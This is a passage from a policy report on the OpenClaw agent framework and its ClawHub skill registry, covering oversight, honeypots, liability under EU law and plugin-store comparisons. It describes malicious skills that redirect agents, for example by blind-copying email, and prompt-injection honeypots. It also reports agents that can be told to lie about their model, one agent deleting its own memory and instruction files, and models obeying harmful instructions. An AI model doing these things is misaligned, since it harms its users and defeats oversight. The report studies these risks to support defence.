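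Human reviewers can judge whether an instruction makes sense for a skill's purpose, which scanners do badly. But ClawHub scans thousands of new skills and updates every day. Even at 2,000 a day and ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 42 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the flagged skills would still take more than 3,100 hours, at ten minutes for each of the 18,800 flags.

Reviewing the most popular skills first would take much less work. The top 1% on ClawHub, about 650 skills, accounted for 21% of downloads in June. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in under three weeks. Someone would also have to check updates. An attacker might inflate a skill's downloads, as O'Reilly did, but that would bring the skill to a reviewer's attention. Operators would still need safeguards, such as a sandbox, to limit the damage from less popular skills and from anything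 the reviewer missed.

Xiong and Zhang recommend a review queue instead of automatic blocking. Registries could use their search for signs of privileged actions to choose which skills to review first, once someone has tested its accuracy. They also want registries to show which version was checked, when, and whether by a program or a person. This would take little effort and would let operators see whether anyone had read a skill before they installed it.

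## Who can see what these agents do?

ClawHub can scan a skill before an operator installs it, but gets no record of how the agent then uses it. OpenClaw runs on private machines, and each outside party sees only what reaches its own systems. The operator could see nearly everything the agent does, but she may be using it so that she doesn't have to watch.

| Party | What it sees | What it misses | What it can stop |
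|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Messages, commands and results on her own computer | Whatever she doesn't read, and what scripts do out of sight | The agent itself, and its access to her accounts |
| Registry | Published files, publishers' accounts, download counts | Everything after installation | New downloads |
| Model provider | The text the agent sends to its model, and the replies | Work done with other models | Use of its own models |
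| Employer | Its own devices, network and accounts | Agents on private computers and cloud accounts | Access to company systems |
| Website | Requests to its own pages and services | Often, whether an agent sent them, and on whose instructions | Requests and accounts on its own site |
| Outside researcher | Public listings, machines open to the internet, visits to decoy servers | Private installations and most ordinary use | Nothing directly |

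### The operator's records

OpenClaw keeps its session data on the operator's computer, so the operator can check which commands the model requested and what they returned. If a skill runs a script, the session contains the script's output but not necessarily the files it read or the addresses it contacted. A code plugin can act without any request from the model. To see these activities, the operator would also need operating system or network logs, which few people who just want a calendar assistant are likely to read.

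An agent with broad access can also damage the evidence of what it did. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent deleted its own memory and instruction files. A copy of the logs on another machine would survive such a deletion.

Even with complete logs, people may not be able to tell why an agent did something. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which includes an analysis of OpenClaw's code from February, describes a lack of tools for working out why an agent misbehaved and for investigating break-ins. Several companies and academic groups were working on such tools at the time of the tests.

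### ClawHub's withdrawn data

ClawHub can't remove copies of a skill that people have already installed, and its counters don't show how many there are. Xiong and Zhang left the install counts out of their analysis because the data reported to the registry undercount installations.

During Xiong and Zhang's study, ClawHub withdrew public access to the registry's Git history and the text of users' comments. A Git history records each change to a set of files, so outsiders could use it to compare a skill before and after a suspicious update. They could also check the comments for warnings from other users. Xiong and Zhang give no reason for the withdrawals, which may have a harmless explanation, such as privacy or hosting costs.

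Xiong and Zhang could test the scanners on only 276 skills because so few still matched their March archive. A more recent archive would probably have allowed a much larger test. Without the public history, researchers who want an up-to-date archive have to keep downloading the registry themselves.

### Model providers and local models

A model provider sees more of what an agent does than any other outside party, because it receives the agent's context with every call, including the results of commands and the contents of files the agent has opened. This access allowed Anthropic to reconstruct GTG-1002's espionage operation in detail, and it also lets the company follow trends across many attackers. Among the accounts Anthropic studied over a year, the share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. The study covers only attackers the company caught,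 so better detection could explain part of the increase.

Attackers can limit what any one provider sees by dividing the work among models. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cite an early experiment with Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus. Attempts to produce malicious code succeeded 43% of the time when the task was split between the two models, and 3% when the models were used separately. Both models are long out of date, but attackers have since combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against the Mexican government. MJ Rathbun's operator also switched between providers.

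A model that runs on the operator's own hardware sends nothing to a provider. It is unclear how many agents work this way. Providers can't count agents that never contact them, ClawHub's download counts don't record which model an agent uses, and internet scans detect the framework rather than the model behind it. The popularity of open-weight models, which anyone can download, doesn't show how many agents run locally either, because an operator can rent one from a hosting company that may be able to see the traffic.

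Weak performance used to be a good reason not to use a local model, but that is changing. In April 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.1 beat closed rivals on a test of vulnerability analysis, according to its developer. The best open models still need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has, but that is probably less of an obstacle for a well-funded attacker than for someone who wants help with email.

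A provider can close an account, but the operator can then enter another company's access key in OpenClaw and continue with the same memory and skills. A provider could also refuse all requests from a particular framework, which it could often recognise by the standing instructions in the context. This would block every honest user of the framework, and because the code is open, a determined operator could rewrite those instructions. Both measures work best against someone who needs a model that only one company offers.

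### Employers and websites

An employer can monitor the agents it has registered. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, Microsoft's identity service Entra can flag a registered agent that suddenly signs in more often than usual or opens unfamiliar files.

Agents that employees set up privately are harder to find. CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, points out that an employee may run OpenClaw on a personal cloud account and give it access to work systems. A company that scans only its own internet addresses won't find that installation, but it may notice strange logins to the employee's work account and can then revoke the password.

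Employers also can't simply steer everyone towards a safer local agent. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight agent frameworks and found none that both runs mainly on the user's own machine and has enterprise-grade security. It also classified more than 50 derivatives of OpenClaw, which an employer searching only for OpenClaw might miss.

A website can record what an agent does there without identifying it as an agent. Google does this, for example, when an agent checks its operator's calendar. The timing of an account's activity can suggest that an agent is running it, as it did in GitHub's records of MJ Rathbun's activity, but a website doesn't receive the operator's messages to the agent.

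Checking for bots only at login isn't enough. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises data from Human Security, a company that protects websites from bots. Bots' attempts to take over accounts fell by more than 30% in a year, but attacks after login quadrupled. These figures cover only Human Security's platform.

### Counts of exposed installations

Outside researchers can't look inside private installations, but they can count those reachable from the public internet. By default, OpenClaw's control page opens only on the computer it runs on. Some operators open it to the internet so they can use it from elsewhere, and companies that scan the internet can then find it.

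Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes a rise from about 1,000 exposed OpenClaw installations to more than 21,000 in under a week in January 2026. João Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* cites a somewhat higher figure from the security company Bitsight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports a count of 40,214 from SecurityScorecard, another security company. SecurityScorecard's total had passed 135,000 by the time *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* was published.

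| Count by | Date in 2026 | Method | Exposed installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Page titles with either of two earlier names | 21,639 |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | All those seen during the period | More than 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | February | Its own continuous scans | 40,214, later more than 135,000 |
| CyberDesserts, with Censys data | 31 March | Censys's product label, on four ports | 63,070 |

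The totals differ partly because the number of installations was changing fast and partly because the companies counted different things. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, so a count of addresses would have been 29% lower. Bitsight's total covers 13 days and may include installations that were online only briefly. Censys searched page titles for "Moltbot" and "clawdbot", which could miss copies already named OpenClaw. The March search covered only four ports (numbered entry points on a computer), so it missed any installations using others.

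The blog CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% between February and the end of March. That figure is doubtful because it compares SecurityScorecard's total with one from Censys, and only the blog claims that their methods are comparable. In Censys's data alone, the number nearly tripled between 31 January and 31 March, although the search method had changed. Exposure may have peaked in February, but these counts can't establish how far it fell.

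They also don't show how many people use OpenClaw, because installations reachable only locally or through a protected tunnel don't appear. Most of the installations Censys found still required an access token, so "exposed" doesn't mean that anyone can take control. SecurityScorecard nevertheless considered 63% of the installations it observed to be vulnerable.

Attackers can run the same scans. CyberDesserts reports that on 31 March the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 addresses probing OpenClaw's usual port and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Some of these probes may have been aimed at other software that uses the same port. Between 10 March and 13 April, a decoy server described by the SANS Internet Storm Center received 52 requests that mentioned OpenClaw or other AI products and companies.

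### Decoy servers that look for agents

Such decoys are called honeypots. Because they have no legitimate users, any visit is suspicious. Some imitate AI services to reveal who attacks them. *OllamaDrama* (2026) mentions one called HIVE-AI, which imitates five services, including a "ClawBot". Other honeypots test whether the attacker is an agent.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up decoys that seemed to offer an easy remote login and hid prompt injections in the text shown to visitors. One injection asked language models to enter the meaningless command `cat8193`. An ordinary attack program would ignore this message. A human might obey it but would usually need several seconds, whereas the agents in their tests typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Reworr and Volkov counted a visitor that obeyed as a possible agent, and one that also replied quickly as a confirmed agent.

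In the roughly three months to January 2025, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents. By December 2025, the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16.6 million attempts, 14 possible agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 possible agents are 14 attempts from seven addresses. Two of those addresses differ only in the last digit and account for six of the attempts, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that the total had passed 21 million attempts by early 2026, with the counts of possible and confirmed agents unchanged.

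One possible agent per 1.5 million attempts suggests that agents were rare among attackers who scan the internet for easy logins, but it is weak evidence about other attackers. Spies who have already chosen a target have no reason to visit a random decoy, and the test misses people who use AI only for part of the work. It may also miss newer agents, because their models are better at ignoring injected instructions.

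Investigators of real attacks often have to rely on luck to find out whether and how the attacker used AI. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that an attacker's use of AI is difficult to prove in practice, and describes one case as unusual because the attacker had left a development framework on a device. In another campaign, Unit 42 identified the model DeepSeek and the open-source framework Hermes Agent only because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and settings.

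*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tested decoys that don't depend on such mistakes or on prompt injection. One leaks three passwords and tokens in a log. Frameworks differ in which kinds of secrets they hide from the model, so the secret an agent uses is a clue to its framework. The decoy also leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds to test when the framework times out, and checks whether the framework runs several commands at once. In laboratory tests, these clues identified the right framework in 92% of runs with four candidates, and in 87% of the runs with OpenClaw.

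Other decoys prompt the agent to name its model before letting it in. Many agents first give the name of an older model, so Pasquini and colleagues ignore a list of common false names and accept the first plausible answer that remains. If there is none, they compare the agent's writing style with samples from known models. Together, these methods identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs on two decoys.

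An attacker can defeat the questions by telling the agent to lie. In a test with six models, 92% of the agents told to lie gave the false name, and the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of identification by writing style fell much less, from 81% to 77%, but the system had already seen samples from all six models. An attacker could also change OpenClaw's time limits or its rules for hiding secrets.

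The researchers ran these tests with agents they had set up themselves, so the tests don't add to the count of agents in real attacks. The tests identify software rather than people, so two attackers who both use OpenClaw with the same model may look alike.

### Identifiers, and who would refuse them

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose giving each agent a lasting identification number, protected by cryptography. The agent would present this number to each service it contacts, along with a description of its model, its permissions and the people responsible for it. The service could check the number in a registry. In one example, a hospital's agent submits claims to an insurer. If the agent starts requesting a patient's old records, the insurer can see that this is outside the agent's stated permissions, block it and contact the hospital.

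An identifier might have helped Shambaugh too, since GitHub could have used it to forward his complaint to MJ Rathbun's operator. But the operator wanted to stay anonymous and could have left the identifier out unless GitHub required one. Even with such a requirement, an agent that works through an ordinary browser can pass for a human visitor.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that most agents running on attackers' own models would have no identifier, and that attackers could steal identifiers or keep changing them. They expect identifiers to help mainly by letting services recognise legitimate agents and look more closely at the rest. This requires many agents to carry identifiers that services can read, but dozens of incompatible schemes are already emerging. The researchers would therefore start with critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals, where regulators could require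 identifiers.

Sorting traffic this way is awkward for open-source agents because it would group a hobbyist's unregistered agent with an attacker's. If websites treat that group badly enough, honest operators will also have a reason to disguise their agents as humans.

An agent that shows the same number everywhere also creates a privacy problem, because websites can combine what they know about its operator's purchases, reading and appointments. The description attached to the number could reveal where the operator works or expose a company's business processes to competitors. A different number for each website would protect the operator better, but it would make it harder for several victims to discover that the same agent had attacked them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend more research into privacy-preserving versions.

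### Shared logs and incident reports

With identifiers, organisations could keep a log for each agent and use it to reconstruct an attack. Storing these detailed logs may conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which says organisations should keep no more personal data than they need. Someone also has to read the logs, and in some security teams as many as 99% of alerts are false alarms, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. In one controlled test, analysts finished their investigations 45% to 61% faster with AI. But attackers can hide a prompt injection in text that is logged and then read by an AI system.

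Mittelsteadt and colleagues also want companies that provide agent services to report attacks in a common format, and to pool what they know in an international exchange with cloud hosts and other infrastructure companies. If one provider saw an agent scouting a network and another saw it writing malware, they could discover that both were part of the same attack. Companies may be reluctant to share this information, and privacy law may prevent them from sharing some of it.

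The exchange would work best for agents that use commercial services. If an operator runs OpenClaw with a local model on her own computer, no model provider has anything to report. Unless she reports an incident herself, the first warning would have to come from the people or websites her agent harmed.

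## Who is responsible, and what have governments done?

When an agent with a third-party plugin harms a stranger, at least five parties had a chance to prevent it: the operator, the plugin's publisher, the registry, the framework's maintainers and the model provider. The law places most of its duties on businesses. Many plugins and OpenClaw itself are free, so a victim may have a good case but no defendant who can pay damages.

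### A leaked tax return

Suppose a self-employed accountant in the EU runs OpenClaw with a rented model and a free email skill from ClawHub. A line in the skill's file tells the agent to blind-copy every message to an outside address, as in the malicious email skill that Liu and colleagues found. The agent emails a client his tax return, and a criminal who receives the copy takes out a loan in the client's name.

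The publisher knew what the skill did, and stealing data this way is a crime in most countries. But the client would first have to find out who runs the account.

The accountant chose the skill, connected her mailbox and kept OpenClaw's default of running commands without approval. She could have read the file, or required approval for each message and noticed the extra address. Because she handles her client's data for work, the GDPR requires her to protect it and usually to report a leak within 72 hours of learning about it. If she failed to protect the data, the client can claim compensation from her. He can find her more easily than anyone else involved, though she may know less than most of them about what went wrong.

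ClawHub was already hosting the harmful line when the user installed the skill. Its scanners may have flagged it, but they flag so many harmless skills that the user could reasonably have ignored the warning. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a service that hosts other people's content is generally not liable for it unless the service knows of something illegal and fails to act quickly. The slow removals of February 2026 would count against a registry under that rule, though the Act may not cover free registries.

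OpenClaw's maintainers knew that a skill can redirect an agent, and they chose to leave approvals and the sandbox off by default. They never saw the skill running on the user's computer, but if they had made the agent request approval by default before writing to a new address, she would have had a chance to stop the leak.

The model provider received both the skill's text and the command with the hidden recipient. Its model could have refused the command or asked the accountant about it. But the model could not reliably tell theft from an accountant's habit of copying her mail to an archive, and the accountant had installed the instruction herself.

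OpenClaw's MIT licence disclaims liability. The client never accepted that licence, but he still can't easily claim compensation from the project. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to apply it to products that reach the market after that date. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses like the fraudulent loan or reputational harm like Scott Shambaugh's.

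### The AI Act's exemption

Article 2(12) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, with three exceptions. The Act still applies if someone puts the system on the market or into use as a high-risk system, for instance to screen job applicants. It also applies to practices that the Act bans, such as manipulation that causes significant harm, and to systems with transparency duties under Article 50, such as the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

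The third exception matters most for agents that write to strangers. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that emails clients or sets up a profile on MoltMatch seems to fall under that rule.

It is less clear who the provider is, because the OpenClaw project publishes a framework without a model and each operator connects it to one. An operator can also take on a provider's duties by turning a general assistant into a high-risk tool. If a small firm told its OpenClaw agent to rank job applicants, the exemption would probably not help the firm.

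The Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and most of its transparency duties since August 2026, but its high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Act also requires providers of new general-purpose models to document those models, and providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. None of these duties would have required anyone to check the accountant's email skill.

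### The Cyber Resilience Act

A second EU law deals more directly with software security. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and are supplied in the EU as part of a commercial activity. Software that is free of charge can still be commercial, for example if its maker earns money from other services through it or demands personal data for reasons unrelated to security or compatibility.

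The main duties fall on manufacturers, who develop a product or have it developed and market it under their own name. They must assess the product's security risks, show that it meets the requirements, and fix vulnerabilities, usually for at least five years. Manufacturers who build open-source components into a product must also check them, for instance by looking at their update history or running extra tests. If they find a vulnerability in a component, they must tell its maintainers and, where applicable, share the fix.

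The European Commission adopted guidance on these rules on 27 July 2026. It is not binding, but it indicates how the Commission reads the law. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, makes it possible to place most of the people around OpenClaw:

| Who | Likely position under the CRA |
|---|---|
| A volunteer who contributes code to OpenClaw but doesn't control releases | No duties |
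| An individual who publishes a free plugin and earns nothing from it | No duties |
| An individual who sells a code plugin | Manufacturer |
| A company that sells software built on OpenClaw for customers to install | Manufacturer, with a duty to check the OpenClaw code it includes |
| A company that offers an MCP server only as a remote service | Usually outside the CRA |
| A registry that only hosts plugins | Not a distributor through hosting alone |
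| An organisation that maintains a free framework for others to build on | Probably an open-source software steward |

A hobbyist who adds a donation link does not count as a manufacturer under the law, even if the donations exceed her costs, unless donating is in practice a way of paying for access. However, the law's preamble lists donations above cost as a possible sign of commercial activity, with an exception for people who don't intend to profit.

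Skills made only of text may also fall outside the law if they don't count as software. The European Union defines software as the part of an information system "which consists of computer code". The law firm BCLP, in *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, takes this to include all code that lets someone give orders to a computer. A SKILL.md file also gives orders to a computer, but in English. If a court decided that plain instructions are not code, a publisher could sell a text-only skill without becoming a manufacturer. Skills that include scripts would be easier to classify.

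The skill money-radar steered its users towards products that earned its publisher a commission. Because of that commission, supplying the skill in the EU would probably have been a commercial activity. Whether the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applied would then depend on how much of the skill was code, even though its recommendations caused the harm.

### Is the OpenClaw Foundation a steward?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act created the role of open-source software steward for organisations that support free software without selling it. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to specific open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures their viability. In *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, written for the Eclipse Foundation, Rybczynska (2025) notes that nobody had formally defined this role before and that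 many questions remain about its responsibilities.

The OpenClaw Foundation fits the definition well. It is a non-profit with ten full-time staff that looks after one particular product. Under the preamble, software counts as intended for commercial use if companies that build it into their own products regularly contribute to it, and Tencent offers services based on OpenClaw and pays full-time maintainers.

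Stewards' three main duties are to have a written security policy that covers how developers handle vulnerabilities, to cooperate with the authorities, and to report certain attacks. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. If a steward breaks the rules, the authority must order it to correct the breach, according to OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*. The European Commission confirms that the authority can't fine the steward. An order without a fine may have little effect on an American foundation, especially if it has no office in the EU.

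There is also some doubt about who controls OpenClaw. Under the Commission's guidance, the responsible party is whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development and releases. Steinberger, who works for OpenAI, makes the technical decisions. If the authorities considered him responsible as an individual, the free version would fall outside the CRA. If they considered OpenAI responsible, they would have to determine whether it earns money through OpenClaw, for example from ChatGPT subscriptions that people use with it. The foundation is the most natural candidate, because it exists to look after the project.

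Lawyers and open-source groups also disagree about when stewards' duties begin. The CRA's reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of its other rules apply from 11 December 2027. LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects* assumes that stewards have had to report since September. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*, a law firm's edition of the text, gives December 2027 as the start date for the whole article on stewards, including the paragraph that extends the reporting rules to them. The earlier date seems more likely to reflect official practice. In June, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, demonstrated how a manufacturer or steward would file a report, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), though participants at that meeting were still asking which reporting channels stewards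 could use.

Even from the earlier date, the foundation might not have to report a case like the accountant's. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the time limit for reporting starts only when there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited a vulnerability. OpenClaw usually doesn't say a vulnerability exists when an agent uses its existing permissions to follow a harmful skill. An authority could disagree, because the CRA also counts weaknesses and susceptibilities that an attacker can exploit as vulnerabilities.

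Stewards must also report severe incidents, but only those that affect systems they provide for developing the software. A break-in at the project's code repository would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether a wave of malicious uploads to ClawHub would, because ClawHub mainly distributes other people's plugins. The Commission was also preparing guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act interact, which as of June it hoped to adopt by the end of 2026.

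### China's limits and local support

In March 2026, the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw on office computers in state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks because agents could leak data or delete it without permission. It also objected to OpenClaw's energy use.

Local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around OpenClaw. Investors looked for companies that might profit from the "lobster trade", named after the project's mascot.

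The two policies are compatible if the main aim is to protect the state's own data while letting private companies experiment. A ban covering office computers is also relatively easy to enforce, since the employer controls them. But it only restricts what operators may use and gives publishers no new duties. It protects a bank's customers from a malicious skill on the bank's computers, but not the clients of a private accountant who installs the same skill.

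### NIST's standards work and other advice

The United States began with standards rather than legal requirements. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme for AI agents, run by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three areas of work: voluntary guidelines that help industry write standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research into agent security and identity. The National Science Foundation helps fund the security of open-source projects, including agent protocols.

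NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April. This work could eventually support agent identifiers, and NIST also wants its security tests to help consumers compare products. The programme's stated aims include "cementing U.S. dominance", so it is meant to promote agents as well as make them safer. The guidelines are voluntary, and in an American version of the accountant's case the binding rules would come mainly from older law, such as the federal computer crime statute for the publisher and state negligence law for the accountant.

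Other governments have given advice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, and recommended limiting what a model can do if an attack succeeds. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026, asking organisations to restrict agents' access and make particular people accountable for them. ENISA has published advice on using package managers safely, which is relevant because plugins reach users in much the same way. By June it had also drafted advice on secure updates.

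| Measure | Status | Whom it concerns | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Law | Providers and users of certain AI systems | Mostly from August 2026 |
| CRA, reporting duties | Law | Manufacturers, and on one reading stewards | From 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Law, through national legislation | Manufacturers and some other businesses | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
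| CRA, main duties | Law | Manufacturers and stewards | From 11 December 2027 |
| China's OpenClaw restrictions | Official restrictions | State bodies, state-owned enterprises and banks | March 2026 |
| Commission's CRA guidance | Not binding | Anyone who has to apply the CRA | 27 July 2026 |
| NIST's agent standards work | Voluntary | Mainly industry | From February 2026 |
| British, Singaporean and ENISA guidance | Advice | Developers and organisations | From December 2025 |

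### Should volunteers have duties?

The open-source community's main objection to the CRA was that it could make people stop sharing their work. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU's Cyber Resilience Act* reports this criticism of the original draft. *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem*, on Bert Hubert's website, is more sympathetic to the law's purpose. It argues that open-source software should be secure because most commercial products consist largely of it, but describes the drafts as ambiguous and the law as full of problems.

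The objection is strongest for unpaid maintainers. They can't pay for a security assessment, and they may be asleep or on holiday when a 24-hour deadline starts. They can also abandon the project at any time, which would leave its users without fixes. Steinberger, for example, was losing money on OpenClaw every month in early 2026 and reportedly had too much to do when researchers warned him about malicious skills, and a legal duty would not have given him more time.

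However, the final law leaves out most of the people this objection is about. Contributors and individuals who publish free software have no duties under it, and stewards face no fines. OpenClaw has also changed since February, and a foundation with paid staff can write a security policy and send a report within a day. For a small publisher, the greater burden may be working out whether the law applies.

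The first argument for duties is that software failures harm people other than those who make the software. In the CRA's preamble, the European Union argues that insecure products create costs for users and society, and that users often lack the information to choose safer ones. The accountant's client had no choice at all. When a bad default causes the harm, maintainers can also prevent it more easily than anyone else, because they can change the default once, while every operator would have to find the setting individually. As long as others bear the losses, maintainers have less reason to put up with complaints about a stricter default.

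The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, says maintainers shouldn't carry this burden alone. Its *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness Report* (2026) calls for "shared responsibility", in which organisations that use open-source software work with the projects on security. This would be fairer, since those organisations often have more money than the maintainers. But it depends on companies that may not be ready. The foundation's *Taking Stock of the State of European Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) Compliance* reports that 39% of manufacturers were still unaware or unsure of their obligations. Shared responsibility also doesn't help when no company is involved, as when an operator installs a free framework and a free skill.

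The two sides are partly arguing about different people. The case for imposing duties is strong for organisations that have staff and control the defaults, but weak for someone who shares a text file. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) makes roughly this distinction. Its main duties don't apply until December 2027, so it is too early to say whether it will drive projects away or make them safer.

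Public money could ease the conflict. The European Commission plans a fund for open-source maintenance under the EU's next long-term budget. The CRA also allows for voluntary security assessments, which users, companies or governments could pay for so that developers don't have to. Both would reduce the cost of prevention for volunteers, but if the accountant's client wanted compensation, he would still depend on her insurance, her savings or the police finding the publisher.

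## Would closed plugin stores be safer?

Instead of giving volunteers legal duties, one could leave plugins to a company that runs a store and decides what it offers. OpenAI and Google already run such stores. Both have let harmful add-ons through, sometimes for years, but they can switch off a bad add-on after people have installed it, which ClawHub can't do.

### Three meanings of "open"

"Open" can refer to the framework's code, the right to publish plugins without review, or the choice of model. OpenClaw is open in all three ways, so it's easy to blame one of them for a problem that another causes.

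Malicious plugins come mainly from publishing without review. TrojanPony's fake skills targeted users of Claude Code, a commercial product, so using a company's agent does not protect people who install strangers' skills in it.

Open code creates a different risk, because anyone can remove an approval prompt or a limit and share the modified version. This mostly helps people who want to misuse their own agents. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default because its developers chose that setting, and a company with closed-source code could make the same choice.

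Letting operators choose any model weakens the provider's control over misuse, because a banned operator can switch to another model. The choice of model could also affect how well an agent resists harmful skills. But several of the commercial models tested in *Skill-Inject* often obeyed obviously harmful instructions, so limiting operators to commercial models wouldn't be enough to make agents resist harmful skills.

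### OpenAI's GPT Store

A GPT is a custom version of ChatGPT. Its builder writes instructions, switches on tools and can add files, much like someone writing a skill. OpenAI controls the code and the model, but anyone can build a GPT. OpenAI uses automated checks, human reviewers and user reports to find GPTs that break its rules.

For *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues searched the GPT Store for 10,000 common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024 and found 755,297 GPTs. A language model scored each one's name, description and suggested questions for signs of forbidden uses. Two of the researchers then checked the 3,166 highest-scoring GPTs and agreed that 2,051 were misused, or 0.27% of all the GPTs found.

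That is close to the 0.16% of skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, but the two figures measure different things. Most of the 2,051 GPTs openly offered users something forbidden, such as betting tips or help with disguising AI-written text, whereas a malicious skill harms its own user. A better comparison is the 446 GPTs (0.06%) that displayed web addresses VirusTotal flagged, many of them for phishing. Even these can't run programs on a user's computer, because GPTs run on OpenAI's servers, as Liu and colleagues point out.

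Within two weeks, OpenAI removed 1,316 of the first 1,804 GPTs that the researchers reported. Because GPTs run on OpenAI's servers, removal leaves no working copies on users' machines. But five builders made new versions of GPTs that OpenAI had removed.

The store's rules didn't prevent violations either. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 4,592 of the connections that link GPTs to outside services. Only 5.8% clearly disclosed what data they collected, and several collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibits.

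A more recent study, *Do No Harm?* (2026), found little sign that users check GPTs. Of the 6,233 medical GPTs it covered, 91% had no ratings, and one author had published 690 of them. Most of ClawHub's skills have no stars or comments either. Ratings and stars aren't equivalent, but users don't necessarily review what a company-run store offers.

### Browser extensions

The Chrome Web Store is a closer match for a skill registry, because extensions run on the user's computer and can read what she does in her browser. For *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) crawled the store daily from March 2020 to March 2024 and collected 366,617 extensions, along with the labels Google gives to extensions it takes down.

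Google had labelled 5,647 of the extensions as malware, or 1.5%. This is almost ten times the rate for skills in Liu and colleagues' study, but it includes everything Google caught over four years, while Liu's team examined the skills available in a single month. The rate also depends heavily on which violations are counted. Google had taken down about 41% of all the extensions for breaking some rule, often a much less serious one. The extension study doesn't show how many bad extensions Google rejected before publication, and review may help most at that stage.

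Moreno and colleagues found that Google often missed copies of extensions it had already banned. They compared what extensions do and identified 17,021 that were still available although they closely resembled ones Google had removed. Most of those in the largest groups only replaced the page that opens in a new tab. Removing a rule-breaking extension took months or even years. Liu and colleagues suggest the same kind of comparison for catching copied skills. Despite its much greater resources, Google doesn't seem to have used this fairly simple check well.

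Later cases show that an extension can pass review and turn harmful afterwards. In December 2025, ThaiCERT's *Warning for Chrome and Edge Users* summarised Koi's findings on a group called ShadyPanda, whose extensions had over 4.3 million installations. One of them, Clean Master, dated from 2018 and had Google's "Featured" and "Verified" badges, according to eSecurity Planet's *4.3M Users Exposed in ShadyPanda’s Long-Running Browser Hack*. In mid-2024 an update let the attackers run new code in users' browsers every hour.

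Koi found a second failure the same month. The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) reports that Urban VPN and related extensions, with more than eight million installations, copied users' conversations with AI chatbots and sent them to the publisher. Nearly all the extensions carried the "Featured" badge. These cases show that a badge can give a harmful publisher credibility, but they don't show how often reviewed extensions fail.

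*Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) has a newer count of 341 malicious extensions, 187 of them from earlier reports. It is a collection of known cases, so it can't be turned into a rate either. (That Koi also first counted 341 malicious skills is a coincidence.)

### PyPI and npm

PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript packages, let people publish without review, as ClawHub does. *MalGuard* (2025) provides the figure most comparable to Liu and colleagues' rate for skills. The researchers scanned all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. Their detector flagged 144, and human reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious, or 0.18% of all the packages scanned. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) examined 91,949 packages over 37 days and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, or 0.10% of the total.

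The match with skills is only approximate. PyPI (2025) reports just over 130,000 new projects for the whole year, about 360 a day, so both studies probably counted updates to existing packages as well, whereas Liu's team counted each skill once. If all 113 malicious packages in *MalGuard* were new projects, about 0.8% of new projects would have been malicious.

| Study | What it counted | Share | Comparable with the rate for skills? |
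|---|---|---|---|
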